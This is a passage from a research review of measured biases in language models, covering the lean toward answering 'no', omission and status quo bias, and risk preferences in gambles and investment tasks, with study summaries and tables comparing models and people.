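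Such a friend may still be a poor adviser to someone who doesn't share the principle. In the Reddit experiment, people chose to help about equally often whether or not helping required action, so a model with a large *t* would be applying a standard that few of its users seem to hold. An adviser who follows the rule never gives up more than *t* in any one decision, so the harm ranges from trivial to serious depending on the size of *t*. OMIT can't be used to estimate *t*, because its dilemmas don't vary how much is at stake.

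## The tendency to answer "no"

A chatbot biased toward answering "no" tells an unhappy employee to leave if the question is "Should I stay?" and to stay if the question is "Should I leave?" A chatbot with an omission bias advises staying in both cases, so an experimenter who asks only "Should I leave?" can't distinguish the two biases.

People tend to lean toward "yes". Survey researchers have known for decades that people agree with a statement more often than they pick the same view from two options, a habit called acquiescence bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder found that most of the models they tested leaned toward "no", even though models learn from text that people wrote. Later work shows that this isn't true of models in general, and that part of the lean has little to do with the word "no" itself.

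### Legal texts in three languages

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models nine tasks on legal texts (seven in English, one in German and one in Polish). The neutral wording offered two options, such as "valid" or "void" for a contract clause. Four other wordings turned the first option into a yes/no question: "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?", "Don't you agree...?" and "Do you disagree...?"

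In English, switching from the neutral wording to the plain yes/no question increased the number of answers equivalent to "no" in all five models. The increase ranged from 31% for Llama-3.3-70B to 203% for Mistral-Small-24B, which chose the second option for 690 of 3,394 texts under the neutral wording and answered "no" to the yes/no question for 2,088. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish. In German, the same switch increased these answers by 132% for Llama-3.1-8B and reduced them by 24% for GPT-4o.

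Braun concludes that in English the models are biased toward the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The "disagree" questions are the real test, because answering "no" to them accepts the clause as valid. The paper reports more "no" answers to these questions too in four of the five models, but it compares them with the number of "void" answers under neutral wording, even though "no" here means "valid". Every model gave fewer "no" answers than it had given "valid" answers under neutral wording. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, gave 1,390 "no" answers, compared with 2,915 "valid" answers.

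A simpler check compares a model's answers to "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?" about the same text. A consistent model answers "no" to exactly one of the two, so its share of "no" answers is 50%. The percentages below are calculated from the English counts.

| Model | "No" to "Do you agree?" | "No" to "Do you disagree?" | "No" overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33% | 41% | 37% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 58% | 22% | 40% |
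| Gemma-2-27B | 25% | 47% | 36% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62% | 8% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 43% | 51% |

In this comparison, four models lean toward "yes" and GPT-4o leans neither way. GPT-4o was also the exception in the early version of Cheung, Maier and Lieder's paper. So the increase of 31% to 203% is real, but a pull toward the word "no" explains it poorly. The models may instead have been reluctant to accept whichever description the question proposed. The neutral question also named "valid" first every time, so a preference for the first option would have made "valid" look more popular than it was.

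### The direction varies

Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, used questions with known answers, half of them "yes" and half "no". Some were about general knowledge, such as whether an iguana or a trolley basks in the sun. Others gave a sentence of context first, for example that Chao is making Yan's job easier, and then asked whether Chao is helping Yan. They tested 16 fairly small open models from four families and measured the lean as

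lean = (number of "yes" answers − number of "no" answers) / number of questions

With no instructions or examples in the prompt, all four model families leaned toward "yes" on the general-knowledge questions, and three leaned toward "no" on the questions with context. Adding an instruction and two worked examples reversed the leaning in some cases.

Bhatt and Ivanova then tried to remove the lean. One method measured how much more probable the model found "yes" than "no" when given no question, and subtracted this from its answers. This often overcorrected, and in one setting it produced an average lean about as large in the opposite direction. The other method measured the average gap between "yes" and "no" on 80% of the questions in a dataset and used it to correct the answers to the remaining 20%. This brought the lean close to zero and slightly improved accuracy on average. A single correction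 per model is therefore not enough, because the lean depends on what the questions are about.

The successful method also relies on knowing that half the correct answers are "yes". Nobody knows the correct share of "yes" answers for questions like "Should I quit my job?" A researcher can avoid this problem by asking every question in two opposite wordings, since a consistent adviser must then say "yes" to one of them.

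*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that current models, including ones trained to reason, still have an extreme bias on logic questions, some toward "yes" and others toward "no". Song, Yu and Yoon (2025), in *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models tend to answer "no" when they don't know enough to answer, and that adding relevant context or an "I don't know" option generally reduces this. The same could happen when models give advice, because people who ask for it often leave out most of their circumstances, though Song and colleagues studied questions of fact.

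### Order and labels in moral questions

Avoiding the words "yes" and "no" does not solve the problem, because models can also favor a label or a position. In the Moral Machine questions about crashing cars, models choose "Case 1" or "Case 2". Oh and Demberg, in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that in Takemoto's version, continuing straight was always one case and swerving always the other. A model that always answered "Case 1" would have seemed to have a firm preference about swerving. When Oh and Demberg balanced the order and tested a partly different set of models, they found it hard to say that these models preferred either option. Takemoto's data therefore provide little evidence about omission bias.

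They also put the same scenarios to four open models in 16 formats, changing only details such as the labels, the order or the punctuation. Llama-3.1-70B was the most stable of the four, but it made the same choice in all 16 formats for only 12.6% of the scenarios. Its answers changed least when one option was clearly better. On average, a change of format altered its choice in 22% of cases when the two groups differed only in size, and in 70% when they differed only in gender.

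### Separating the word from its position

In an ordinary yes/no question, a model could be drawn to the word "no", to its usual position as the second option in "Answer yes or no", or to the negative verdict it expresses. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separates these possibilities with 1.35 million trials on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Huang tested some models with different amounts of reasoning, for a total of 23 configurations. The 20 dilemmas come almost unchanged from Cheung, Maier and Lieder's experiments. The main results use 18 of them, because some models refused to answer the two about a vet.

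The first variation is the polarity of the question. The model is given a dilemma and asked in one trial whether it approves of a course of action, and in another whether it opposes the same course. The second variation is the printed order of the answer options, "yes or no" or "no or yes". The following example shows how the two variations combine for an invented model.

| Instruction | "Yes" to "Do you approve?" | "Yes" to "Do you oppose?" | Lean |
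|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer yes or no" | 20% | 10% | 0.20 + 0.10 − 1 = −0.70 |
| "Answer no or yes" | 40% | 30% | 0.40 + 0.30 − 1 = −0.30 |

A consistent model's two "yes" shares add up to 100%, which gives a lean of zero. This model's lean is negative in both orders, so it favours the word "no" whether it comes first or second. The average of the two leans, −0.50, is the effect of the word. Half the difference between them, −0.20, is the effect of position, with the minus sign showing that the model favours the second answer. The two effects add up to −0.70 in the usual order and partly cancel in the reverse order, leaving −0.30. The model's opinion also affects its answers, since it approves ten points more often than it opposes in both orders.

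Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest lean in the study, −0.91, which means it answered "no" about 95% of the time. It therefore usually declined both to approve of a course of action and to oppose it. The word accounted for −0.70 of the lean and the position for −0.21. By the same arithmetic, printing "no" first would reduce the lean to about −0.48. The exact values are somewhat uncertain because only 43% of this configuration's sets of matching questions had a readable answer to every question.

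### The pull of an affirmative verdict

The third variation replaces the answer words with neutral labels. For example, the model might answer "A" for yes or "B" for no, with the letters swapped in half the trials and the order swapped too. Averaging over all the versions cancels any bias toward a letter or a position. The remaining bias is toward whichever answer means "yes" or whichever means "no", which Huang calls verdict attachment.

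GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked almost unbiased in the ordinary yes/no format, with a lean of −0.08. When letters stood for the answers, it had a pull of +0.42 toward "yes", choosing that letter about 71% of the time. This was not a tendency to approve of the course of action, because half the questions asked whether the model opposed it. Results were similar when numbers or plus and minus signs replaced the letters.

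| Configuration | Lean in yes/no format | From the word | From the position | Verdict pull with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no reasoning | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5, no reasoning | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, no reasoning | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
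| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.02 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning | −0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.02 |

In this table, only Claude models lean strongly toward "no", and Claude Sonnet 5 leans slightly toward "yes". The results therefore don't support a general claim that language models say "no" too often.

The results also depend on how the question is reversed. "Do you oppose...?" is an unusual question. Cheung, Maier and Lieder had instead rewritten the whole question so that "yes" meant the other course of action, which is closer to asking "Should I stay?" and "Should I leave?" When Huang did the same for three configurations, Luna's verdict pull fell from +0.42 to +0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, and a pull of −0.29 toward the word "no" appeared. The pull toward "no" also grew from −0.70 to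 −0.85 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from −0.40 to −0.58 in Claude Haiku 4.5. All three models therefore tended to answer "no" to the more natural questions. This supports the original finding for these models and suggests that Luna's +0.42 came from the approve/oppose wording.

### Close decisions and the effect of reasoning

A model's lean shows mainly when it has no strong opinion. Huang first estimates the model's stance on each dilemma, θ, from ratings on numerical scales. It runs from −1, for the course that a moral rule supports, to +1, for the course that weighing costs and benefits supports. A standard S-shaped curve then gives the chance that the model picks the cost-benefit course:

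chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

Here *m* is the pull toward "yes" (negative for a pull toward "no"), and *s* is small for a decisive model. The sign before *m* is plus when picking the cost-benefit course takes a "yes" and minus when it takes a "no". With *m* = −0.2 and *s* = 0.2, a model that is undecided on a dilemma (θ = 0) picks the cost-benefit course 27% of the time if that takes a "yes" and 73% if it takes a "no". The same pull hardly matters when the model has a firm opinion (θ = 0.8), where the figures are 95% and 99%.

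A small lean is therefore stronger evidence of a weak pull when the model was close to undecided on many dilemmas. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas and had a lean of only +0.01, which suggests that it has little pull in either direction. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on just three, so its small lean is weaker evidence. In a test on ten new dilemmas, the formula predicted an average word pull of −0.44 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and the observed average was −0.49. Its predictions for individual dilemmas were poor.

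Reasoning before answering shrank the largest leans. Claude Opus 5 went from −0.32 to −0.04 at its maximum reasoning setting. Reasoning didn't help everywhere, though. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, the effect of the position almost disappeared, but the effect of the word stayed at about −0.15. GPT-5.4-mini developed a lean of +0.19 toward "yes" at low reasoning effort, which fell to +0.11 at high effort. Song and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning tends to strengthen the lean toward "no" on questions of fact.

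### Asking for a decision in words

Huang also prompted the models to choose one course of action and state it in their own words, without using yes, no or a letter. Two other models, from different families, then read each answer and recorded the course of action chosen.

Both readers found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 answers. They agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both had scored, and they never recorded opposite decisions. Within each configuration, the decisions tracked the numerical ratings closely across dilemmas (median correlation 0.87). The models seem to have fairly stable judgments on these dilemmas, which a single yes/no question can hide. Averaging the yes/no answers over both polarities and both orders recovered the judgments equally well.

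Tests that force a yes or no therefore need more than one wording. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would seem to object to nearly everything if it were asked only whether it approves, and to almost nothing if it were asked only whether it opposes. A ranking of models based on one wording would partly reflect how they react to the format.

However, free text does not remove omission bias. A correlation stays the same if every answer shifts by the same amount, so a value of 0.87 is compatible with a general preference for inaction in both the free answers and the ratings. Researchers still need paired questions with different defaults to detect that preference.

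### "No" and inaction in OMIT

OMIT has those paired questions, but doing nothing is always the "no" answer, so a model's net inaction tilt is the sum of its preference for inaction and its pull toward "no". Huang's arithmetic for printed order would also separate these two. If a model had a tilt of +0.17 in OMIT and +0.05 in a reworded version where doing nothing is the "yes" answer, the average, +0.11, would be its preference for inaction, and half the difference, 0.06, would be its pull toward "no". Lee and colleagues measured the tilt only with the original wording.

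Claude Sonnet 4.5 took both tests, and its tilt in OMIT was +0.17. A pull toward "no" about a fifth as strong as in Huang's experiment would be enough to produce that whole tilt. The model may still have an omission bias, because the pull varies between tests. The model answered "no" to about 59% of OMIT's questions and about 95% of Huang's, although both allowed only yes or no. One likely reason is that it was close to undecided on all 18 of Huang's dilemmas. OMIT also asks "Will you...?" rather than "Do you approve?"

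OMIT's higher rates on contested dilemmas could come from a principle against intervening that matters only when the outcomes are nearly equal. Under the formula for close decisions, a tendency to answer "no" would produce the same pattern, because it also has the most effect when the model is undecided.

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues told eight models to ignore the yes/no question at first, state a general moral principle about the situation, and only then answer. The average both-inaction rate fell from 0.300 to 0.207 and the both-action rate rose from 0.062 to 0.111, which cut the average tilt from about +0.24 to +0.10. Some of the original tilt may therefore have come from the question's form, though stating a principle could also weaken a real preference for inaction. In Llama-3.1-8B, however, the both-inaction rate rose from 0.491 to 0.896.

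We can't tell from Huang's data how much of the tilt is omission bias, because the moral scale runs from following a rule to weighing costs and benefits, and either can involve acting or doing nothing. Several dilemmas appear in both an action and an omission version. Approving of a course is also different from carrying it out. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", it contradicts itself but doesn't show a preference for doing nothing.

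## Preference for the current state and for preset options

Status quo bias could affect an assistant's advice even when there is no moral dilemma, such as when a manager asks whether to stay with the present supplier. Researchers have tested models for this bias much less than for omission bias in moral dilemmas, and the results conflict. In the largest test, models on average preferred change. In a later experiment, GPT-4.1 followed the status quo far more than people did on one question, but it was playing the part of a survey participant.

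### Moving the label between two options

*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases. Its status quo test presents two options and labels one as the current state of affairs. A second version moves the label to the other option. A model with a status quo bias will switch its choice to follow the label, rather than choose the same option on its merits in both versions.

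The decisions came from 200 management scenarios, such as a clinical operations manager deciding whether to start the next phase of a drug trial. GPT-4o filled in the details to make five pairs per scenario, so each model was tested on 1,000 status quo pairs. The models could reason freely before choosing a point on a seven-point scale. Using a scale instead of yes-or-no answers rules out a bias toward the word "no". The researchers also reversed the order of the options in a random half of the tests.

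The score is usually the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one, signed so that a positive score means bias toward the current option. Suppose 1 means a firm preference for supplier A and 7 means a firm preference for supplier B. A model that answers 2 when A is current and 6 when B is current gets (6 − 2) / 6, or +0.67. A model that answers 6 and then 2 prefers whichever supplier is new, so it gets −0.67.

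The average status quo score was strongly negative, and GPT-4o scored −0.43. The only other bias with a strongly negative average was the disposition effect, people's habit of selling investments that have gained value and keeping those that have lost it. The models preferred to sell the investments that had lost value.

The direction of these scores is easier to interpret than their size. Moving from 1 to 2 on the scale counts as 0.5, but moving from 6 to 7 counts as only 0.14, so −0.43 doesn't translate into a share of changed decisions. No people took the test, and they might also have leaned toward change, since asking about an alternative to the current practice could suggest that the practice has something wrong with it.

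Still, the result is hard to reconcile with a general preference for inaction. Keeping the current arrangement usually means doing nothing, so an omission bias should have raised the scores. GPT-4o was one of the four models that favoured inaction in the moral dilemmas of Cheung, Maier and Lieder, but here it leaned towards change.

Loss aversion, a common explanation of status quo bias in people, doesn't fit the models' results well either. The models averaged +0.33 on the loss aversion test, and GPT-4o scored +0.62. GPT-4o also showed almost no endowment effect (0.06), the tendency to demand more for something one owns than one would pay to get it.

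All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier, so these scores are mainly of historical interest.

### The same tests in CogBias

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reused these tests in *CogBias* on GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They sampled 100 pairs for each of the 30 biases, which they call judgment biases. (This Huang is not the one who studied yes/no answers.)

Their main results pool all 30 tests. The average answer shifted between the two versions of a question by −4.3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, −7.7 for Llama and −2.7 for Qwen. These figures can't show whether the models favoured the status quo, because a negative shift means something different in each test. The accuracy measure can't show this either, because it counts an answer as correct when it matches the answer to the other version. A model that always preferred change would look just as biased as one that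 always resisted it.

Adding an instruction to think carefully and rely on objective facts lowered accuracy on the judgment biases by 4.4 points on average. Status quo bias was not among the five biases with the largest gains or the five with the largest losses, so its accuracy must have changed by between −11.6 and +4.5 points. The instruction may therefore have raised or lowered it.

Huang and colleagues also searched Llama and Qwen for a pattern of activity that separates prompts encouraging mental shortcuts from prompts warning against them. Subtracting this pattern while the models answered reduced biased answers on the judgment tests by about 28%. However, in a control experiment, subtracting random patterns of the same size worked about as well. In Llama, the bias score fell by 0.121 with the learned pattern and 0.111 with random ones. In Qwen, it fell by 0.120 with the learned pattern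 and 0.123 with random ones. The improvement may come from disturbing the model in almost any way, so it is weak evidence that the researchers found where these biases are stored.

### People answering a chatbot

*Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026) provides the only direct comparison with people. Each of the 1,100 participants, most of them in Britain, answered one of three questions adapted from Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questionnaire. The questions were about a road safety budget, an inherited investment and a teaching job at one of two colleges. A chatbot asked the question but gave no advice.

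Each question had a neutral version and two versions in which one of the options was the status quo. Pilli and Nallur measured the effect of the label with Cohen's *h*:

*h* = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

Here p₁ is the share of people who choose an option when it is the status quo, and p₂ is the share who choose it when the other option is. The result is 0 if the status quo label makes no difference and about 3.14 if everyone chooses the option with that label.

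For the budget, *h* was 0.78. Only 14% chose to spend 60% on car safety and 40% on highways when the current split was 50/50, but about half did when 60/40 was the current split. The effect was 0.46 for the college job, well below the 1.26 in the original study, and a negligible 0.08 for the investment. (Some percentages in the paper's table of choices don't fit these effect sizes, apparently because entries are swapped, so the effect sizes are the safer figures.)

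Before asking the question, the chatbot either asked simple things, such as whether the person liked pop music, or set comparisons that required arithmetic and memory. The harder conversation took more mental effort but did not measurably change the status quo bias. People therefore still show the bias when a chatbot asks the question, though its strength depends heavily on the subject.

### GPT-4.1 playing the participants

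Pilli and Nallur then had GPT models take the place of each participant. A model received the person's age, sex, country and other details, along with the conversation so far, and answered the same question. In the mildest of three instructions, they described the model as a participant in a research study. In another, they asked it to answer as naturally as a person would in everyday life. In the third, they told it to be highly susceptible to biases, including status quo bias.

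The table gives the effect of the label (*h*) after the simple conversation.

| Question | People | GPT-4.1 as a participant | GPT-4.1 answering naturally | GPT-4.1 told to be biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety budget | 0.78 | 1.50 | 0.99 | 2.78 |
| Investment | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 2.77 |
| College job | 0.46 | 2.78 | 2.78 | 2.19 |

The college job is the clearest case of a model showing a stronger status quo bias than people do. With the mildest instruction, GPT-4.1 chose the prestigious College A about 88% of the time when neither college was the status quo (calculated from the paper's accuracy figures). When the scenario had it already working at College B, its preference reversed and it chose to stay at B every time.

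The budget result is less striking than the effect sizes suggest. By the same kind of calculation, GPT-4.1 chose the 60/40 split 55% of the time when it was the current split, close to the human figure. The gap comes mostly from choices when it was not, where the model never chose 60/40 and 14% of people did. After the harder conversation, the model's effect fell to 0.89, compared with 0.79 for people.

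On the investment question, GPT-4.1 almost always picked the moderate-risk company, whichever option it was told it had inherited. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found that labelling an option as the status quo has less influence on people with a strong preference, although the college result shows that this doesn't always hold for GPT-4.1.

Pilli and Nallur conclude that the models reproduced human biases "with precision". Their precision score measures only whether a statistically significant bias appeared in the same places as in people, so an effect of 2.78 in a model counts as a match for an effect of 0.46 in people.

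### Imitating a biased person is not giving advice

The college effect may be large partly because the researchers set the model's temperature, which controls the randomness of its answers, to zero. At this setting, the model gives its most probable answer each time, so it can choose the same option every time even if that option has only a 60% probability. A group of people who each had a 60% chance of choosing that option would still split.

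The participants' details added little variety to the model's answers. When the researchers replaced people's replies in the conversation with random text, the model's predictions hardly got worse. GPT-4.1's "participants" were perhaps closer to one participant answering many times, so comparing its effect size with that of 1,100 different people is rather unfair.

The role given to the model also matters. Telling GPT-4.1 to be biased raised the investment effect from 0.15 to 2.77, so it can produce a status quo bias on request. Even the mildest instruction gives it a role in a psychology study. As with the moral dilemmas, a model in that role could give the answer textbooks report for human subjects and still advise a real professor to move.

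GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini still showed a bias when they saw only the question, with no role, personal details or earlier conversation. This is the best evidence that the result isn't just acting. The test is also closer to what a user would see, but Pilli and Nallur don't report the size of the effect for each question in this version, so it can't show that the models are more biased than people.

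In their companion paper, *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), GPT-4.1's choices on the investment question matched those of 76% of the participants when it was given a participant's role and the conversation, but only 28% when it saw only the question. About three quarters of the participants had chosen the moderate-risk company, so the model must have chosen the high-risk one most of the time when it saw only the question. Its choices when playing a participant are therefore a poor guide to what it would recommend.

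The companion paper uses the same 1,100 people and GPT-4.1 figures, so it doesn't independently confirm the status quo results. It adds three open models and 548 people who answered questions about framing, the effect of describing the same outcomes in different ways. In 10 of 12 comparisons with the mildest instruction, GPT-4.1-mini matched people in whether they showed a bias. Llama 4 did so in 5 and GPT-5 in 4. Half of the comparisons concern framing, so these totals don't rank the models by status quo bias.

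The first paper reports that GPT-5, given the mildest instruction, had a precision of 0 for status quo bias, meaning that it reproduced none of the effects that people had shown. The stronger-than-human effect in GPT-4.1 is therefore not representative of models in general, or even of OpenAI's later ones.

### Preset options and AI agents

An AI agent that books a flight will encounter preset options, such as a pre-ticked box for travel insurance. None of these papers tests how a model reacts to one. Pilli and Nallur studied only conversations, and in the first paper they suggest an experiment with a default checkbox in a visual interface.

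The results for status quo labels may not apply to preset options, such as a pre-ticked insurance box on an airline's website. A label describes how things have been, whereas a ticked box determines what happens if the agent does nothing. The agent could also take the tick as a recommendation from the airline. A model that prefers change in management scenarios might therefore still leave the insurance in the basket.

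Researchers could measure this by giving an agent and a group of people the same booking, with the insurance box already ticked in half of the agent's trials and for half of the people. The effect of the preset is the difference in how often the two halves end up with insurance. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's formula gives a rough human baseline of about 18 percentage points when the two options are equally popular. A 50-point difference in the agent would suggest that it amplifies the human bias, but the final comparison should use the human result from the same booking page.

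An agent that overlooked the box would produce the same gap as one that preferred to leave it alone. Another version of the page could require a click to either accept or decline the insurance, while still marking one choice as standard. If the gap disappeared, the agent had either overlooked the default or followed it because it required no action. If the gap remained, the mark was influencing the choice. The user's instructions should also leave the decision fairly open, because an agent told to buy the cheapest ticket has a good reason to remove the insurance however the page is set up.

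## Risk preferences in lotteries and investment tasks

In a lottery question, the model chooses between a sure amount and a gamble, and usually neither choice means doing nothing or keeping the status quo. Lotteries therefore measure risk aversion largely separately from omission bias and status quo bias. They also provide a clear benchmark, because anyone can calculate which option pays more on average.

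In the first tests, models tended to be cautious. By late 2026, several leading models were choosing the option with the higher expected value, at least in simple gambles, but they were more cautious when the question involved large sums, other people's money or a pension fund.

### Early models

Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2024), in *How Ethical Should AI Be?*, asked 30 chat models from 2023, including GPT-4 and the Llama 2 family, whether they were risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. They put the question to each model 180 times. The answers included all three but skewed toward "risk-averse", which several models gave more than 70% of the time.

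They also gave each model an imaginary 10 dollars, 100 times over. The model could put any part of it into a risky asset that would either double the investment or lose it all, with a 50% chance of each. The average investment ranged from $0.71 for Llama-2-70B-chat to $10.00 for a small model called baichuan-vicuna-7b, which invested everything every time. The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same with $100 or $500. (In a later experiment, the researchers made one model more cautious by fine-tuning it on examples of ethical behaviour.)

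This task is better for ranking models by risk preference than for classifying them as risk-averse, risk-neutral or risk-seeking. An investment of *x* dollars returns either 2*x* or nothing, which averages *x*, so the model's expected total is $10 whatever it invests. A risk-averse investor should therefore invest nothing and a risk-seeking one everything, while a risk-neutral investor, who cares only about the average, has no reason to prefer any amount. An investment of $4 is thus compatible with risk neutrality, even though it looks cautious.

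### Two comparisons with people

In 2025, two groups compared models with people and found differences in both directions.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, used the bomb risk game. The player decides how many of 100 boxes to open. Each box adds to the winnings, but one hides a bomb that wipes them out. Opening *k* boxes pays *k* points with a probability of (100 − *k*)/100, so the average payoff is

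*k* × (100 − *k*) / 100

Expected winnings are highest at 50 boxes. A player who values winnings of x at x^a, the formula used earlier for certainty equivalents, should open 100*a*/(1 + *a*) boxes, or about 33 when *a* = 0.5.

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B were more risk-averse than the human players. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B were less risk-averse and nearly always opened exactly 50 boxes. That is the risk-neutral choice, but it may instead reflect a tendency to pick the midpoint, since DeepSeek-V3 also gave exactly half its money in a public goods game. Replacing the open question with a list of 21 options changed the answers significantly in 11 of 20 combinations of model and game.

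In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the Cambridge Gambling Task to five models and 120 people. The player sees ten boxes, some red and some blue, and bets on the colour of the box that hides a coin. The split varies from 6:4 to 9:1. Betting on the more common colour has a positive expected value even at 6:4, so a player who wants only to maximise average winnings should always bet as much as possible on it.

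OpenAI's o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet about 90% whatever the odds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bet more than 60%, GPT-4o generally less than 50% and Gemini 1.5 Pro typically less than 30%. People bet around 25% when the odds were poor and much more when they were good. In a statistical model fitted to all the bets, GPT-4o and Gemini were more risk-averse than people, and the other three were less risk-averse.

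The models also adjusted their bets less than people did as the odds changed, which a single label such as "risk-averse" doesn't capture. Gemini's low bets were similar to people's at odds of 6:4 but too low at 9:1.

### Reasoning models follow the expected value

o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, published in February 2026, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) found a split between such models and ordinary conversational ones. They gave 20 models and 360 Americans the same pairs of gambles and varied the order, the explanation requested and whether the wording described gains or losses. They then correlated each model's choices with those of an imaginary player who always maximises the expected payoff.

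The choices of the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations between 0.86 and 1 with those of the payoff-maximising player, while leading conversational models such as GPT-4.1 had correlations below 0.5. Neither group chose much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42 with people's choices. People's choices had a correlation of only 0.14 with the payoff-maximising player's, probably because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. These correlations show how predictable the models are, but not which group is more cautious.

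Ge and colleagues also replaced the stated odds with a list of past outcomes, such as 15 payments of $100 and five of nothing. All the models then moved away from maximising the expected payoff, the reasoning models modestly and the conversational models a great deal. Someone choosing between two investment funds usually has a record of past returns but no stated odds, so tests with exact percentages may overstate how closely a conversational model will follow the expected payoff.

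Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, also found that models' choices moved closer to maximizing expected value when they reasoned first. A small model, Qwen3-4B, switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble once the gamble was worth more on average. However, it strongly preferred a gamble with known 50% odds to one with unknown odds. The researchers had matched the two gambles' expected values, so this preference didn't lower the model's expected winnings. A tougher test would offer a larger prize for the gamble with unknown odds.

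Loss aversion also seems weak in recent models' choices. Economists measure it with λ, which is about 2 for people. Someone with λ = 2 accepts a coin toss that could lose $100 only if it could win at least $200. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports values between 0.88 and 1.59 for nine models, whose choices largely followed expected value. When the gamble and the sure amount were worth the same on average, the models tended to take the sure amount. However, in another of Li and colleagues' tasks, in which players learn from experience which decks of cards pay best, four of the five models reacted more strongly to penalties than people did.

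### The 20-token gamble

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), by a team at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, contains the most detailed measurements of recent models. Models chose between a sure amount and a gamble with a 50% chance of paying 20 tokens and otherwise nothing. The sure amount varied from 5 to 15 tokens in steps of one, and each model faced each choice 50 times.

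A model will usually take the gamble when the sure amount is 5 and decline it when the sure amount is 15. The researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to the answers in between:

share choosing the sure amount *s* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b₀ + b₁*s*)))

The curve crosses 50% at *s* = −b₀/b₁, which is the model's certainty equivalent.

For OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. By the x^a formula, 7.57 corresponds to an *a* of about 0.71, which is clear but moderate risk aversion. The gamble is worth 10 on average, but Mikaelson and colleagues count 9.49 as perfect risk neutrality because the sure amounts rise in one-token steps. A risk-neutral model may turn down a sure 9 but take a sure 10, which gives a fitted value of about 9.5.

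OpenAI's smaller models approached risk neutrality less directly. The smallest fell from 8.97 tokens in the first generation tested to 7.06 at GPT-5.4, while the mid-sized one rose from 7.23 to 10.02 between the first two generations. By GPT-5.6, models of every size were within half a token of neutrality.

### Rewordings and the stability of Claude Opus 5

Mikaelson and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant changes to the question affected the certainty equivalent. They wrote 37 rewordings, including one in the style of a drill sergeant and one in the style of a detective novel. Another 30 versions added a sentence, such as "It is a Tuesday" or a remark that a financial adviser would review the answer.

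The certainty equivalents of GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 hardly changed. Claude Opus 5's changed by about 0.9 tokens across the rewordings and by about the same amount across the added sentences, even after the researchers excluded the most variable fifth of the results. It differed by 1.46 tokens depending on whether the researchers presented all eleven sure amounts together or one at a time. When Opus 5 got the same question repeatedly, its answers had a standard deviation of 0.312 tokens, compared with at most 0.034 for the other three models.

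The paper's text mistakenly calls Opus 5 "substantially more stable than the other models". These figures measure variation, so a higher number means less stability, and Opus 5 was the least stable of the four. A single certainty equivalent describes it less well than it describes GPT-5.6.

### Why newer models are closer to neutral

Better arithmetic explains part of the trend. The older OpenAI models were closer to risk-neutral when they saw all the sure amounts at once or wrote out their reasoning, both of which make it easier to calculate an expected value and compare it with the alternatives.

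Mikaelson and colleagues compared an older and a newer model from each of seven families on realistic scenarios and on choices about tokens worth money. The newer model passed up the option with the higher expected value less often in every family except GLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Two other AI models then read the explanations in 13,538 answers that had passed up that option. Most of the models, old and new, had stated an expected value in at least 93% of these answers, and it was rarely wrong. Compared with the newer models, several of the older ones had more often based their choice on the story in the scenario instead of the numbers.

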